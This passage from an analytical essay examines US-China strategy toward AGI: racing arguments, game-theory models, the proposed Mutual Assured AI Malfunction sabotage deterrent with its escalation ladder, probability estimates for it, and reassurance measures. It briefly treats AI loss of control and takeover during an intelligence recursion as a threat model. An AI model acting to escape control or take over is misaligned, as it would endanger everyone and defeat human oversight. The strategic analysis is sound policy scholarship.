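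If the rival adopts AGI slowly, the declining state could use the delay to negotiate, strengthen its nuclear forces or try fast following, but also to prepare an attack. It could put off a war against the rival's armed forces until those forces were about to absorb AGI, but it might have to sabotage the AI project before the rival finished the system or copied it to other sites. Slow adoption therefore makes war much less urgent but sabotage only slightly less so, and nuclear weapons are also less able to deter sabotage.

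## The case for racing to get AGI first

A government that fears a rival's AGI can try to build AGI first instead of attacking. Racing is expensive, but at least at first it does not kill anyone, and it may leave the country stronger even if the feared power shift never comes. Supporters add that a country well ahead of its rivals can slow down without falling behind if its AI systems become dangerous. Critics reply that such a lead might itself provoke a rival to attack.

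### A lasting advantage and time for safety

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made an early case for racing in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his essay *Situational Awareness* (2024). He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could be as decisive as the American-led coalition's technological lead over Iraq in 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in, but the coalition defeated it in a ground war of 100 hours. The coalition had 292 dead and lost 31 tanks, while Iraq lost more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner attributes the victory to a lead of 20 to 30 years in sensors, guided weapons and stealth, and he expects superintelligence to compress a century of military progress into less than a decade.

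He also thinks the leader could find and destroy a rival's nuclear forces. The Gulf War is weak evidence for that claim, because Iraq had no nuclear weapons.

If someone is going to gain this much power, Aschenbrenner wants it to be an alliance of democracies. He fears that a dictator could rule permanently by using AI-controlled police and soldiers who would never rebel. He says he does not know what China's leaders intend, and he is unwilling to stake everything on their restraint. He also expects China to compete hard, and thinks it could build power plants faster than the United States and steal American algorithms. To prevent that theft, he wants much tighter security at AI laboratories as part of the race.

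His argument about safety depends on the size of the lead. The leader might need to pause for six months in the middle of an intelligence explosion, or move much of its computing power to safety research. It could do this and stay in front with a lead of two years, but not two months.

The American lead is about four to eight months by late-2026 estimates, so a six-month pause would use up most or all of it. Aschenbrenner's argument therefore supports widening the lead before AGI arrives, but it does not show that racing with the current lead would be safe. The leader would also have to be willing to give up part of its lead, and a government that had raced because it feared its rival would probably still fear it when the time came to slow down.

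Aschenbrenner considers a safety treaty fanciful. He argues that governments that understood superintelligence well enough to fear it would also see the advantage of getting it first, and either side could break the treaty and race ahead. He would rather have the United States win and then enforce safety rules on others. His model is the nuclear non-proliferation regime, in which other countries got help with peaceful nuclear technology in return for forgoing nuclear weapons.

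Aschenbrenner had a financial interest in the subject. Lawfare reported in 2024 that he was raising millions of dollars for an investment fund built on his thesis. In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach finds that his forecasts have a mixed record and are more convincing on computing and energy than on politics. For example, commercial deals and looser export controls do not fit the security response that Aschenbrenner expected.

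### What officials mean by a race

In November 2024 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, called for a "Manhattan Project-like program" dedicated to "racing to and acquiring" AGI. This was the first of its 32 recommendations, according to MeriTalk, a news site about government technology.

The White House used similar language in its AI Action Plan of July 2025, which has "Winning the Race" in its title and calls victory for the United States and its allies "imperative". The critical forum post *Please Don't Win the AI Race* quotes President Trump declaring that America will win. In the military press, Zweibelson's *Strong Artificial Intelligence* (2026) expects AI to surpass human cognitive ability within a decade and to disrupt strategic thought immediately and totally, though this is one writer's view and not official policy.

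These statements use "race" in more than one sense. Katzke and Futerman point out that most American politicians want a general technological lead over China, which does not require a race to superintelligence. In *Against racing to AGI*, Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum (2025) define racing more narrowly. A country races if its main aim in AI development is to reach AGI before anyone else. Such a country would avoid rules that might slow its own developers and would try to slow its competitors. They did not think such a race had begun in 2025. Governments were investing relatively little in the most advanced systems, researchers were still moving between leading laboratories and countries, and developers were publishing many of their best models.

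The original Manhattan Project is a mixed precedent. AI Frontiers' *Why Racing to Artificial Superintelligence Would Undermine America's National Security* points out that the bomb gave the United States unparalleled influence, but the arms race that followed brought the country closer to destruction than ever. President Kennedy put the chance that the Cuban missile crisis would escalate to nuclear war at between one in three and even.

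### Kreps on speed and ambiguity

Sarah Kreps defends speed for a different reason, one that doesn't depend on anyone winning. In her chapter of the volume she wrote with colleagues, she argues that the most dangerous time is the approach to AGI, when governments know that something powerful is coming but cannot tell how close their rivals are. She draws on Robert Jervis's account of the security dilemma, in which a state that cannot tell whether a rival's new capability is defensive assumes the worst, and its response alarms the rival. Such uncertainty contributed to crises over Berlin, Korea and Cuba between 1945 and 1962. AI is harder to judge than missiles were, because much of the progress is in data, code and private computing clusters.

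Faster development would leave less time for such mistakes. Kreps also expects that once AGI arrives, it will help governments avoid them. Governments could use it to simulate how a blockade might escalate, or how an adversary would interpret a threat. Rivals whose simulations produced similar forecasts would be less likely to misread each other.

She thinks other governments would need to see enough to follow progress, such as test results and the amount of computing power behind a model, but she does not ask developers to publish everything. She accepts that an open state could lose out to a secretive one, and that leaders might trust an AGI when it is wrong.

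Kreps's argument applies to wars that start from misjudgement, but much less to the commitment problem. Faster development makes that problem worse because more of the power shift happens each year. Kreps assumes that full AGI is 15 to 30 years away, so racing could shorten a long ambiguous period and still leave some time to adjust. If AGI were two years away, cutting that to one would remove little ambiguity and make the shift more abrupt.

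Speed and openness may also conflict. Miles Brundage, in the same volume, argues that competition already leads AI companies to cut corners on safety. The volume's editors ask whether it would also make transparency less likely. A government that expected AGI to give it a decisive advantage would have little reason to show its rival how close it was to building it.

### When racing is the rational choice

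*A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, a 2025 RAND report by Abraham, Kavner and Moon, models the race as a game between two countries. Each chooses either a baseline pace or an accelerated one that puts less effort into reducing risks, without knowing what the other will choose. In the model, exactly one of them develops AGI.

The first country to get AGI receives A, and the other receives B, the value of adopting the technology later. If both choose the same pace, each has an even chance of coming first. If only one accelerates, the slower country's chance is x, which is less than one half. If either country accelerates, both lose c, which stands for dangers such as uncontrolled AI, new weapons of mass destruction and great-power conflict.

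Accelerating raises a country's expected prize by (0.5 − x)(A − B). If this gain is larger than c, the game is a prisoner's dilemma. Each country does better by accelerating, whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had accelerated. If the gain is smaller than c, the game is a coordination game, in which each country prefers the baseline pace if it expects the other to keep to it, and accelerates if it expects the other to accelerate.

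For example, if A is 10, B is 2 and x is 0.2, the gain from accelerating is 0.3 × 8 = 2.4.

| This country | Its rival | This country's payoff if c is 1 | This country's payoff if c is 4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | Baseline | 6 | 6 |
| Accelerated | Baseline | 7.4 | 4.4 |
| Baseline | Accelerated | 2.6 | −0.4 |
| Accelerated | Accelerated | 5 | 2 |

Accelerating is always the better choice when c is 1, but when c is 4, a country does better at the baseline pace if it thinks its rival is more than 60 percent likely to choose that pace too. Fast following also weakens the case for racing. If a country that came second could copy enough to make B worth 8, the gain from accelerating would fall to 0.6, and mutual restraint would be stable even with c at 1.

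The assumption that a single accelerating country imposes the full cost on both favours racing. It means that a country whose rival is already accelerating adds no danger by joining in, so it should accelerate however large c is. Abraham and colleagues acknowledge that two accelerating countries might create more danger than one. In the example, if the second country's acceleration added more than 2.4 to the cost, that country would do better to hold back and let its rival race alone. The usual claim that a country must race if its rival does therefore depends on how much danger a second racer adds.

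The results change if the game repeats until AGI arrives, which could happen in any round. Each country can now threaten to accelerate permanently if the other does so once. A country that accelerates alone gains a head start only if AGI arrives before its rival responds. If both paces bring in the same income from ordinary AI progress along the way, restraint is stable when c is larger than 2.4 times the chance that AGI arrives in any one round. Restraint was impossible in the single game with c at 1, but in the repeated game it is stable as long as that chance is below about 42 percent.

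Restraint is harder to sustain if accelerating earns more money before AGI arrives, as it probably would for AI companies. It is also harder if the rival is slow to notice the acceleration, because each unnoticed round gives the faster country another chance to reach AGI with a head start. Aschenbrenner's objection to treaties describes the worst case, in which an intelligence explosion lets a cheater win before anyone can respond.

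### When sabotage is an option

Countries in a race can also hold each other back. *Equilibrium Strategies on the Path to Artificial General Intelligence* (Root, 2026) starts with a prisoner's dilemma that the United States and China play once. Economic growth is highest if they cooperate, but in equilibrium each sabotages the other.

Suppose, for example, that two countries' economies each gain 5 if nobody interferes, and that sabotage takes 3 from the victim and gives 1 to the saboteur. Sabotage adds 1 to a country's own total whatever its rival does, so both countries choose it and each ends up with 3 instead of 5.

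Root then adds repeated play, the option of a preemptive strike, and "wonder weapons" that might come from AGI breakthroughs. Each addition strengthens the incentive to compete and makes the situation less stable. Abraham and colleagues, by contrast, find that repeated play can support restraint. In general, repetition encourages restraint only if the victim can retaliate later. If one successful move would leave the victim too weak to respond, both sides have a reason to move early.

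Cooperation becomes possible in Root's model when it includes shared dangers that accumulate over time, such as misuse, misaligned AI and proliferation, which can give both countries a reason to support non-proliferation. In both RAND papers, then, escaping the race depends on governments fearing the technology as well as each other, because a government that believes only in AGI's military promise has every reason to race.

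### The Manhattan Trap

Supporters of racing assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage. If that is true, Katzke and Futerman think the United States could race without a serious risk of war only if one of three conditions held.

- Its nuclear-armed rivals do not understand what superintelligence means. But then they are not racing, and the United States has nobody to beat.
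- It can hide its progress. But a project of that size would probably show in its energy use, buildings, supply chains and the activities of its researchers.
- China thinks it has a good enough chance of winning that it would rather not risk an attack. But this requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

The last condition is a serious problem for Aschenbrenner's argument. A lead wide enough to give the United States time for safety would also give China the most reason to attack, while a lead narrow enough to reassure China would leave no such time. Better security does not solve the problem, because China would have more reason to use force if it could no longer keep pace by stealing from American laboratories, and moving the work to a few guarded sites would make it an easier target.

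Katzke and Futerman also give an example of why a government might race anyway. Suppose the United States believes that building superintelligence carries a 10 percent chance of a fatal loss of control. It also believes that if it holds back, there is a 20 percent chance that China will build superintelligence, leading to either loss of control or Chinese domination, which it considers equally bad. A government concerned only with its own survival would take the 10 percent risk.

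Holding back becomes safer than building superintelligence if an agreement cuts the chance of a Chinese project to 5 percent. It also becomes safer if the American project has more than about an 11 percent chance of starting a war, assuming a war would be as bad as the other outcomes.

Katzke and Futerman therefore call the race a trust dilemma, in which each side prefers mutual restraint but will race if it expects the other to. In their illustration, each side gets 10 if both hold back and 1 if both race. If only one races, it gets 2 and the other gets nothing. With those payoffs, a state should hold back if it thinks its rival is more than about 11 percent likely to do the same. Even imperfect inspections could provide that much confidence. But these numbers assume that being the only side to race is worth a fifth as much as mutual restraint, which supporters of racing deny.

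### How much the case against racing depends on cooperation

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reach a similar conclusion by starting with the racers' own view and changing the payoffs one at a time. They begin with a prisoner's dilemma in which each country gets 3 if neither races and 2 if both do. A country that races alone gets 4, and its rival gets 0.

They lower the payoff from 2 to 1 for the case where both sides race, because a race increases several largely separate dangers, including AI takeover, misuse and preventive war. They also argue that speed hurts safety research, because if AI progresses twice as fast, researchers have half as long to study the systems at each level of ability.

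Supporters of racing reply that safety researchers need advanced systems to study, and may need help from those systems, so slower AI progress would also slow safety research. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum concede that this may be true of technical research. But some dangers require laws, public debate and agreements between governments, which better AI cannot speed up much.

Next, they lower the payoff for racing alone from 4 to 3, because a decisive advantage might require being many steps ahead rather than one. Finally, they raise the payoff for mutual restraint from 3 to 5, because cooperation would reduce the dangers and perhaps the chance of war.

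The conclusion depends on that final change. Without it, if its rival held back, a country would get 3 whether it raced or not. If its rival raced, it would get 1 by racing and 0 by holding back, so a cautious government would still race. The case against racing therefore has to show that a race is dangerous, that cooperation is available, and that cooperation is worth more than winning. Aschenbrenner thinks cooperation is not available.

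Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that no rival is certain to race, and that a country can make its rival race by starting first. They take no position on what a country should do if its rival will race no matter what. In *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?*, Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues (2026) also argue that self-interest could lead countries to a moratorium on superintelligence.

A moratorium would require each side to know that the other was complying. Katzke and Futerman think this is feasible because a superintelligence project would look different from civilian AI. But Jane Vaynman and Tristan Volpe, whose work on arms control they use, argue that AI in general has civilian and military uses that are too similar and too closely connected for traditional arms control. That objection matters more if AGI comes from companies' ordinary commercial work than if it comes from a separate government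 project.

### The best reply to the trap

The best reply to Katzke and Futerman is that racing does a state far less damage than war, so a belief that justifies racing may not justify attacking. A government that sees a 20 percent chance of its rival gaining a decisive advantage might spend heavily on AI as insurance, but still decide that attacking a nuclear power would be worse than living with the danger. In the bargaining model, a state that expects to survive on poor terms has no reason to attack if war would do it enough damage, but it could still have good reason to race. The United States could therefore race and expect China to respond by investing more in its own AI rather than by attacking.

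This reply is weaker when the attack is limited. Katzke and Futerman suggest that a rival might hope to contain the conflict by using cyberattacks or conventional weapons against data centres and chip factories.

The reply also works only if the rival believes it would survive losing the race. Aschenbrenner describes an advantage great enough to destroy a rival's nuclear forces, and American leaders who spoke that way would give China reason to believe it would not.

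A country that races to avoid falling behind therefore gives its rival less reason to attack than one that openly seeks dominance. But the rival may struggle to tell which aim the country has, since either could lead the country to build the largest data centres it can.

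## The case for deterring rival projects by threat of sabotage

A government that cannot tell whether its rival is seeking dominance could threaten to disable any AI project that might achieve it. If each side believed the other's threat, neither would gain much by seeking dominance. *Superintelligence Strategy* (Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang, 2025) calls this arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), after nuclear mutual assured destruction (MAD). Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang co-founded the data company Scale AI.

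*Superintelligence Strategy* argues that a state has two reasons to fear a rival's bid for superintelligence. The rival might lose control of the AI, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and use the AI to dominate other states. An "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do all the research needed to build their successors, could lead to either. The paper gives the example of an AI researcher that works 100 times as fast as a person and runs as 10,000 copies. Even if this made progress only ten times faster overall, it would fit a decade of AI development into a year. The paper describes loss of control as the likely result of a recursion at full speed, even with the best existing safeguards. The threat of sabotage targets projects of this kind and would ideally leave ordinary commercial AI alone.

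Hendrycks and colleagues reject three other strategies. They argue that lifting all restrictions on AI would help terrorists and rival states. A voluntary moratorium would fail because armed forces want the capabilities it would prohibit, and neither side could check that the other was complying. An American Manhattan Project for superintelligence would be visible to satellites, and many of its best researchers would have to be Chinese nationals. Hendrycks and colleagues do not believe China would wait for it to finish without interfering. They combine MAIM with measures to keep advanced chips and dangerous AI models away from terrorists, and with investment in each country's own economic and military strength.

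### A description and a recommendation

Hendrycks and colleagues claim both that MAIM already exists and that governments should work to keep it stable. Someone could accept either claim without the other. A reader might agree that states will sabotage each other's AI projects but see this as a danger to escape, or doubt that the threat deters anyone today but still want governments to build such a system.

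The authors vary in how confidently they claim that MAIM describes the present. They write in the abstract that it "already describes the strategic picture", in the executive summary that states are "already approaching" such a dynamic, and in the introduction that it "could emerge". They also say that MAIM works only if states recognise the situation they are in.

The threat of sabotage deters a government only if the government expects it, however easy its data centres may be to sabotage. American companies have kept building more capable models since March 2025. Either American officials do not expect sabotage, or they do not think these projects have reached the point at which China would act. The second explanation is compatible with MAIM, but it would mean that the deterrent has not yet really been tested.

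### Stopping a project and punishing an attack

Under MAIM, a state mainly threatens to make its rival's project fail, which strategists call deterrence by denial. Nuclear deterrence is deterrence by punishment, because the state threatens to retaliate against an attack with unbearable destruction.

Threats of denial are easier to believe than threats of punishment. China could not plausibly threaten to destroy American cities over a research project, because it would lose its own cities in return. It would risk much less with a cyberattack that ruined months of work on an AI model.

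But denial also gives the other side less to lose. Suppose superintelligence would be worth 10 to a state, and a project to build it would cost 1. If sabotage only made the project fail, the state would gain on average by trying unless it thought sabotage was more than 90 percent likely to succeed. If the rival could also impose losses of 10 whenever it stopped the project, the threshold would fall to 45 percent. A project that earned money along the way would be even harder to deter, because the state would lose less by trying.

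Sabotage might stop a rival's project even if the threat of it deterred nobody, whereas nuclear deterrence has failed if a state has to carry out its threat. MAIM could therefore turn into a long series of attacks on AI projects, each with some risk of escalation, and still prevent anyone from gaining dominance.

Sabotage also differs from nuclear retaliation in its timing. A state with a second-strike capability can wait for an attack and then retaliate. Sabotage has to come before the rival has an AI strong enough to protect itself or disarm others, so it would be preventive. The state would have to act on a forecast and would face a deadline, as Japan's leaders did in 1941.

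In the bargaining model's terms, MAIM is meant to prevent the power shift that would make a deal impossible. In Debs and Monteiro's version of the model, the threat of preventive war deters a state from making investments that its rival is likely to detect. MAIM replaces war with sabotage, which makes the threat more credible but reduces the penalty for a state caught investing.

MAIM would operate alongside nuclear deterrence. The superpowers would be vulnerable to both nuclear attack and sabotage of their AI projects, and fear of nuclear war would limit how forcefully either could act against the other's AI.

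### The escalation ladder

Hendrycks and colleagues arrange hostile actions on a ladder, from the mildest to the most severe.

1. Espionage, to learn what the rival is building.
2. Covert sabotage, to slow or spoil the project.
3. Open cyberattacks on the project's infrastructure.
4. Physical attacks on data centres or their power supply.
5. Wider hostilities, including threats against targets that have nothing to do with AI.

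*Superintelligence Strategy* says physical attacks are probably unnecessary. The final step in escalation is a threat of punishment, so MAIM relies partly on the older kind of deterrence if sabotage is not enough.

The Intercept (2026) reported that Iran used drones to strike Amazon-owned data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, the first deliberate military attack on private data centres. The strikes caused structural damage and cut power. But Iran was retaliating in a war that the United States and Israel had begun three days earlier, so the case is weak evidence that a state would start a conflict to stop an AI project.

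### Measures to keep the standoff stable

The United States and the Soviet Union signed a treaty in 1972 that limited missile defences, because a state that felt safe from retaliation might be tempted to strike first. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar understanding that neither side will fortify its largest data centres. They think fortification would be impractical anyway, since building underground could take three to five times as long as usual and cost several hundred billion dollars. But even a rumour of fortification could persuade a rival that the other side was about to bid for dominance.

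Several of their other measures would help keep sabotage from leading to war. Governments would make the steps of the escalation ladder clear to each other, so that none mistook a limited cyberattack for the start of something larger. They would prepare cyberattacks in advance to avoid having to use bombs. They would also build large data centres far from cities, as the superpowers did with missile silos.

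The remaining measures would help each side tell a dangerous project from an ordinary one. A state could use the threat of sabotage to demand inspections. AI systems might eventually carry out these inspections and report whether a site was following the rules without revealing its secrets. The authors also suggest joint off-switches. They see the standoff as temporary and expect states to adopt better verification because they want the benefits of more capable AI without the risk of attack.

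Some of these measures conflict. Covert sabotage is less likely to provoke retaliation because the victim may take it for an ordinary technical failure, but a developer who blames a software bug has not been warned. Better security would keep terrorists from stealing AI models, as MAIM's proponents want, but it would also keep out the foreign spies on whom MAIM depends. Inspections could also weaken the threat behind MAIM, as better monitoring sometimes does in Bas and Coe's model of nuclear programmes.

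Whether governments could detect a dangerous project in time, and stop it for long, is a separate question on which the critics have concentrated.

### Delaney's three premises

Oscar Delaney of the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) breaks the descriptive claim into three premises and estimates how likely each is. For simplicity, Delaney assumes that the United States is ahead and China is the potential saboteur.

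1. China expects that if the United States alone developed superintelligence, the Communist Party would fall or China would cease to be a great power (about 70 percent).
2. If so, China takes action that delays American AI development by at least six months (about 60 percent).
3. If both of these are true, the United States backs down rather than risk a world war (about 60 percent).

The first premise depends partly on the speed of AI progress. If progress were extremely fast, China might not notice the danger in time, and if it were slow, the United States might never get far enough ahead to threaten China. Delaney thinks a transition lasting months to years would probably give China time to notice and respond. Delaney still doubts the premise, mainly because even a superintelligence would struggle to neutralise China's nuclear weapons before China could react.

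On the second premise, China would have trouble trusting any American promise to respect its sovereignty. Delaney considers an unusual remedy in which the United States would design its AI to refuse to help overthrow foreign governments and to block any attempt to build a new AI without the same safeguard. American leaders might be unwilling to restrict themselves that much. China might also wait, either for fear of retaliation or in the hope of catching up by stealing American models. The United States could also advance in steps that were each too small to justify an attack.

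That last problem may be less serious than it looks, because a vague threat can still deter. Russia does not know exactly what one of its aircraft would have to do for a NATO country to shoot it down, but it would probably be bolder if it knew that no NATO country would ever do so. China could also begin with mild sabotage to show how seriously it took the American project, which would leave time to negotiate.

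On the third premise, Delaney expects the American public to care much more about avoiding nuclear war than about dominating China. China could make concessions easier by offering to limit its own AI development. But American leaders might see backing down as weakness. They might also think China was bluffing, since it has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. Or they might continue the work at better-protected sites.

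### What the 25 percent means

Multiplying 0.7 by 0.6 by 0.6 gives 0.252, or about 25 percent. The same figures imply the chances of the other possible outcomes.

| Outcome | Chance |
|---|---|
| China does not expect to lose its power | 30% |
| China expects to, but does not delay the American project by six months | 28% |
| China causes such a delay, but the United States does not back down | 17% |
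| China causes such a delay, and the United States backs down | 25% |

The multiplication is correct only if the second and third figures are conditional probabilities. The second 60 percent, for example, has to be the chance that the United States backs down if China has already felt threatened and acted. Delaney words the premises this way, so the calculation works. Delaney also calls the premises "largely independent", but multiplying conditional probabilities doesn't require independence.

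If the three figures were instead separate estimates, each made without assuming the other premises, the chance of all three being true could be anywhere from zero to 60 percent. It would be 60 percent if the United States backed down in exactly the cases where China acted, and China acted only when it felt threatened. The premises seem to be connected. Delaney notes, for example, that China would be less likely to act if it expected the United States to escalate. The conditional estimate for the second premise should already take this into account.

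The 25 percent is the chance that MAIM slows AI development by at least six months and the United States also backs down. Delaney describes it as the chance of the delay alone, but that chance is at least 0.7 × 0.6, or 42 percent, because the second premise already includes a delay of that length. In another 17 percent of cases, China seriously damages the project but the United States still means to finish it. Those cases probably carry the greatest risk of war.

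The calculation also leaves out successful deterrence. If the United States expected sabotage and chose not to race, China would have no need to attack. MAIM would have worked as Hendrycks and colleagues hope, but the second premise would be false because no attack had caused a delay. Delaney recognises that holding back might be the best American strategy, but the 25 percent figure excludes that outcome. It is therefore a better estimate of the chance that China could force the United States to stop than of the chance that the threat alone would be enough.

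These are also one researcher's judgements, and small changes to all three would change their product substantially. It would be 15 percent if each were ten percentage points lower and 39 percent if each were ten points higher.

Delaney suggests that Russia may have more reason than China to sabotage an American project, because it cannot otherwise compete in AI. Russia would also have less to fear from sabotage in return, so deterrence would not be fully mutual.

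### Whether MAIM would be worth having

Whether governments should want MAIM depends on what would happen without it. Delaney compares three outcomes: a nuclear war that grows out of sabotage, a negotiated slowdown, and an American race to superintelligence without Chinese interference. A slowdown would give researchers more time to make superintelligence safe, but the United States would have to share the future with China.

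Suppose the extra time raised the chance of building superintelligence safely from 50 to 80 percent, and that someone valued a shared future 70 percent as much as an American-led one. A successful slowdown would be worth 0.8 × 0.7 = 0.56, against 0.5 for the American race. If nuclear war were worth zero, and MAIM led either to a slowdown or to war, MAIM would be better as long as the chance of war was below about 11 percent. If the extra time raised the chance of safety only to 60 percent, the slowdown would be worth 0.42, and MAIM would be worse even with no risk of war.

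The two preferences lead to nearly opposite policies. Someone who prefers MAIM would put data centres in remote places, avoid the highest level of cybersecurity, and try to make China more aware of the dangers of a race. Someone who prefers an American race would protect data centres, spread the work across many sites, and threaten severe retaliation for sabotage. Delaney thinks both should support research into AI safety and into how to verify an agreement.

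### The CNAS report

The same reasoning applies if China is ahead. *Superpowers and AGI*, published by CNAS in August 2026, considers that case among others. Its author, Jacob Stokes, worked on national security in the Obama administration. He assumes that AGI is imminent or already exists, without predicting whether or when it will arrive, and asks how it would affect US-China competition.

Stokes proposes five effects that AGI could have. It could increase a country's economic growth and productive capacity, give it more influence over the world's information, and provide new military capabilities. It could also cause large-scale harm through misalignment or loss of control, and all of these effects could have further political consequences. Hendrycks and colleagues justify sabotage by citing two of these dangers, new weapons and loss of control. The economic and political effects would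 probably take longer to appear, giving a rival more time to respond in other ways.

The incentive for sabotage might change across the report's four phases. While both countries are still pursuing AGI, either can hope to win, and sabotage would mainly delay the other side. The temptation is probably greatest when one country is about to get AGI, because its rival may soon lose the chance to stop it. Once one country has AGI, the rival may be too late, but the leader may want to use sabotage to preserve its monopoly. When both have AGI, neither can prevent the other from getting it. Stokes warns that the phases could blur together if AGI's arrival is neither a distinct event nor something others can observe. A threat to intervene when a rival was about to get AGI would then have no clear trigger.

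One of Stokes's nine recommendations is an exercise on when and how the United States might act against a Chinese AGI project. Stokes also recommends tracking the inputs to AGI and the performance of leading systems, and opening diplomatic channels on AI with allies and China. The exercise and better tracking would help American officials decide what they could not tolerate, and diplomacy would give them a way to tell China.

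The press focused on bombing. Collins (2026), in *Bomb Chinese data centers to prevent development of AGI*, presented it as Stokes's advice. The Chinese news site Guancha ran a similar story, *“鲁莽至极”，美智库竟提议袭击中国数据中心* (观察者网, 2026), which said an American think tank had proposed attacking Chinese data centres and called the idea extremely reckless. The article's summary was more careful and said the report openly discussed such strikes. The article objected that the report used a technology that does not yet exist to justify attacks on civilian infrastructure. CNAS (2026), in its own digest, had introduced the report as a study of how AGI would affect competition between the United States and China.

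None of the nine recommendations calls for strikes, so the headlines about a proposal to bomb China went too far, but they had some basis. Wilkins (2026), in *Former Obama Admin Official Says It's Time To Consider Military Strikes*, quotes the observation that "Data centers can be bombed with conventional munitions." Wilkins also quotes Stokes on milder options, including the suggestion that cyberattacks on AGI might not provoke large-scale retaliation. Stokes wants the government to work out in advance whether and when it would intervene, with strikes as one option, so the word "consider" in Wilkins's headline is close to accurate.

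The exaggerated version could still affect how China sees American intentions. A headline about bombing could alarm Chinese officials, but they would not learn from it what would lead to an attack. They would not learn this from a private exercise either, though it would help American officials find their own threshold. For MAIM to restrain China, Chinese leaders would have to know which projects the United States would not tolerate and believe that it would leave the others alone.

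## The case for restraint, reassurance and resilience

Some writers would focus more on reassuring rivals and protecting a country's own AI projects than on threatening sabotage. They accept that an expected power shift can make a government desperate, and they want to give it less reason to use force by making falling behind less frightening or an attack less useful.

### Three ways to prevent an attack

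Karl Mueller, in the volume by Kreps and colleagues, sorts the options by how they affect an attacker's decision. A government can make attacks likely to fail ("protect and preempt"), make them harmful to the attacker ("threaten and respond"), or make peace more attractive ("reassure and reward").

Protection includes concealing data centres, guarding networks and researchers, and spreading work over enough sites that losing one does not stop it. It does not depend on anyone believing a promise or a threat. But a state has to pay for most of it in advance, and the attacker can choose whichever weak point is left. Protection also deters poorly when an attempt costs almost nothing, as with some cyberattacks. Mueller also counts attacks on the rival's offensive forces as protection, though between the United States and China such attacks could start the war that protection is meant to prevent.

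The threat of punishment deters large attacks better than small ones. American and Chinese forces, including nuclear ones, already give each country good reason not to bomb the other's AI industry. After a smaller attack, though, a follower might accept losing its own AI project if the leader had lost a better one. The leader therefore has to threaten something worse than retaliation in kind, and it may be reluctant to carry out that threat. Putting data centres near civilians would make the threat more believable, because an attack on the centres would be more likely to escalate. The proponents of MAIM want data centres far from cities to avoid that escalation.

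Covert attacks weaken threats of retaliation further, because the victim may not know whom to punish. Suppose an attacker would gain 2 from sabotage and lose 10 from retaliation. The threat deters it only if it sees more than a 20 percent chance that the victim will identify it and respond. The chance would be far higher than that after a bombing raid, but might be lower after a corrupted training run. Mueller adds that attacks small enough to hide may also achieve less, which limits the danger, though a series of them could still do a lot of damage.

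Mueller's case for reassurance starts from Japan in 1941, whose leaders chose a disastrous war because peace looked worse. Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the race to AGI might see their choice the same way. To reassure them, the United States could offer joint research between American and Chinese firms, be more open about its aims, or even leave its data centres exposed. Rewards work best when they continue for as long as the other side behaves well, since a one-off reward gives it no reason to keep its word afterwards. Reputations also change slowly, so a government that races hard while promising to share the benefits should expect rivals to give more weight to the racing than to the promise.

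The three approaches can conflict. A state cannot fully protect its AI projects and also leave them exposed to reassure others, and sharing technology may calm a rival while making it more capable. Mueller therefore favours measures that help with one approach without undermining another. The clearest example is better ways of tracing covert attacks. Most forms of resilience also qualify, because measures such as backup data centres are of little use in an attack. He advises the leading country not to exaggerate AGI's military promise, but concedes that companies looking for investors are heard more widely on this than the government is.

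### What a promise of restraint would have to achieve

Patell and Guest ask how the United States could reassure its adversaries that it would not threaten their survival even if it gained a decisive strategic advantage. They use "restraint" to mean limits on how a country uses AI, not on how fast it develops it. Martin and Kelly (2026), in *A Game-Theory Basis for US-China Cooperation on AI Governance (Part I)*, use the word to mean limits on development, which they consider the rational choice for both the United States and China.

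The promise is narrow, since the United States could still grow much richer than China and win most disputes between them. But it could make a large difference, because in the bargaining model a state that expects to survive, even on poor terms, has much less reason to attack.

The obvious objection is that a state may not keep a promise it made before gaining an advantage. Patell and Guest divide this commitment problem into two parts. The "power shift problem" is that a penalty large enough to restrain the United States today might do little to deter it once AI had made it far richer and stronger. The "type shift problem" is that intentions change, since a new president might have different aims or the same president might become more ambitious once dominance was within reach.

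Their formal model shows why some gestures cannot reassure a rival. Suppose the leading state would lose 10 in a preventive war, and dominating its rival would be worth 20 to an aggressive state but nothing to a restrained one. A restrained state would give up as much as 10 to look harmless and avoid the war. An aggressive state would give up as much as 30, because avoiding the war also preserves its chance of dominance. The aggressive state would match any sacrifice the restrained state was willing to make, so the rival cannot use the sacrifice to tell them apart. This rules out sunk costs, which a state bears immediately and never recovers, and instalment costs, which it bears later whatever it does.

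A penalty that applies only if the state breaks its promise is more useful. In the example, a penalty of 20 or more would stop even an aggressive state from using its advantage. The rival would not need to know which kind of state it faced, since neither kind would gain by breaking the promise. The penalty could be a loss of reputation for breaking a public pledge, which political scientists call tying hands. It could also be a deposit that the state gets back by keeping its promise, which Patell and Guest call a reducible cost.

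Reputation is probably too weak to hold a state to its promise. American voters might not punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary, especially if the country gained from it, and a state with a decisive advantage might no longer need other governments' trust. Deposits avoid that weakness, but if AI made dominance worth 2,000 instead of 20, the deposit would also have to be a hundred times larger.

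### Measures available now

Patell and Guest suggest that the United States combine several modest measures, none of which would be enough alone. They address most of these recommendations to the government, even though companies build the AI, because the government could buy or take over what the companies make. Adversaries may also assume that the government and the companies are closely linked, whether or not they are.

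| Measure | How it addresses the commitment problem | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Regular diplomacy | Gives rivals fresh evidence as American intentions change | Private assurances cost nothing to give |
| Appointing officials with a record of restraint | Makes a turn towards aggression less likely | Officials leave, and power may change those who stay |
| Writing respect for sovereignty into the rules that AI systems follow | Makes the systems less willing to help subjugate a country | Developers cannot yet make AI follow rules reliably, and the government could change the rules |
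| Chips that block certain AI capabilities | Removes some of the means of domination | The technology may take years, and general research could still produce new weapons |
| More congressional oversight of secret AI weapons | Raises the political cost of breaking a promise | New rules might suggest that such weapons are close |
| Stronger congressional control over the use of force | Gives opponents a chance to stop a first strike | An AI attack might fall outside the legal definitions |

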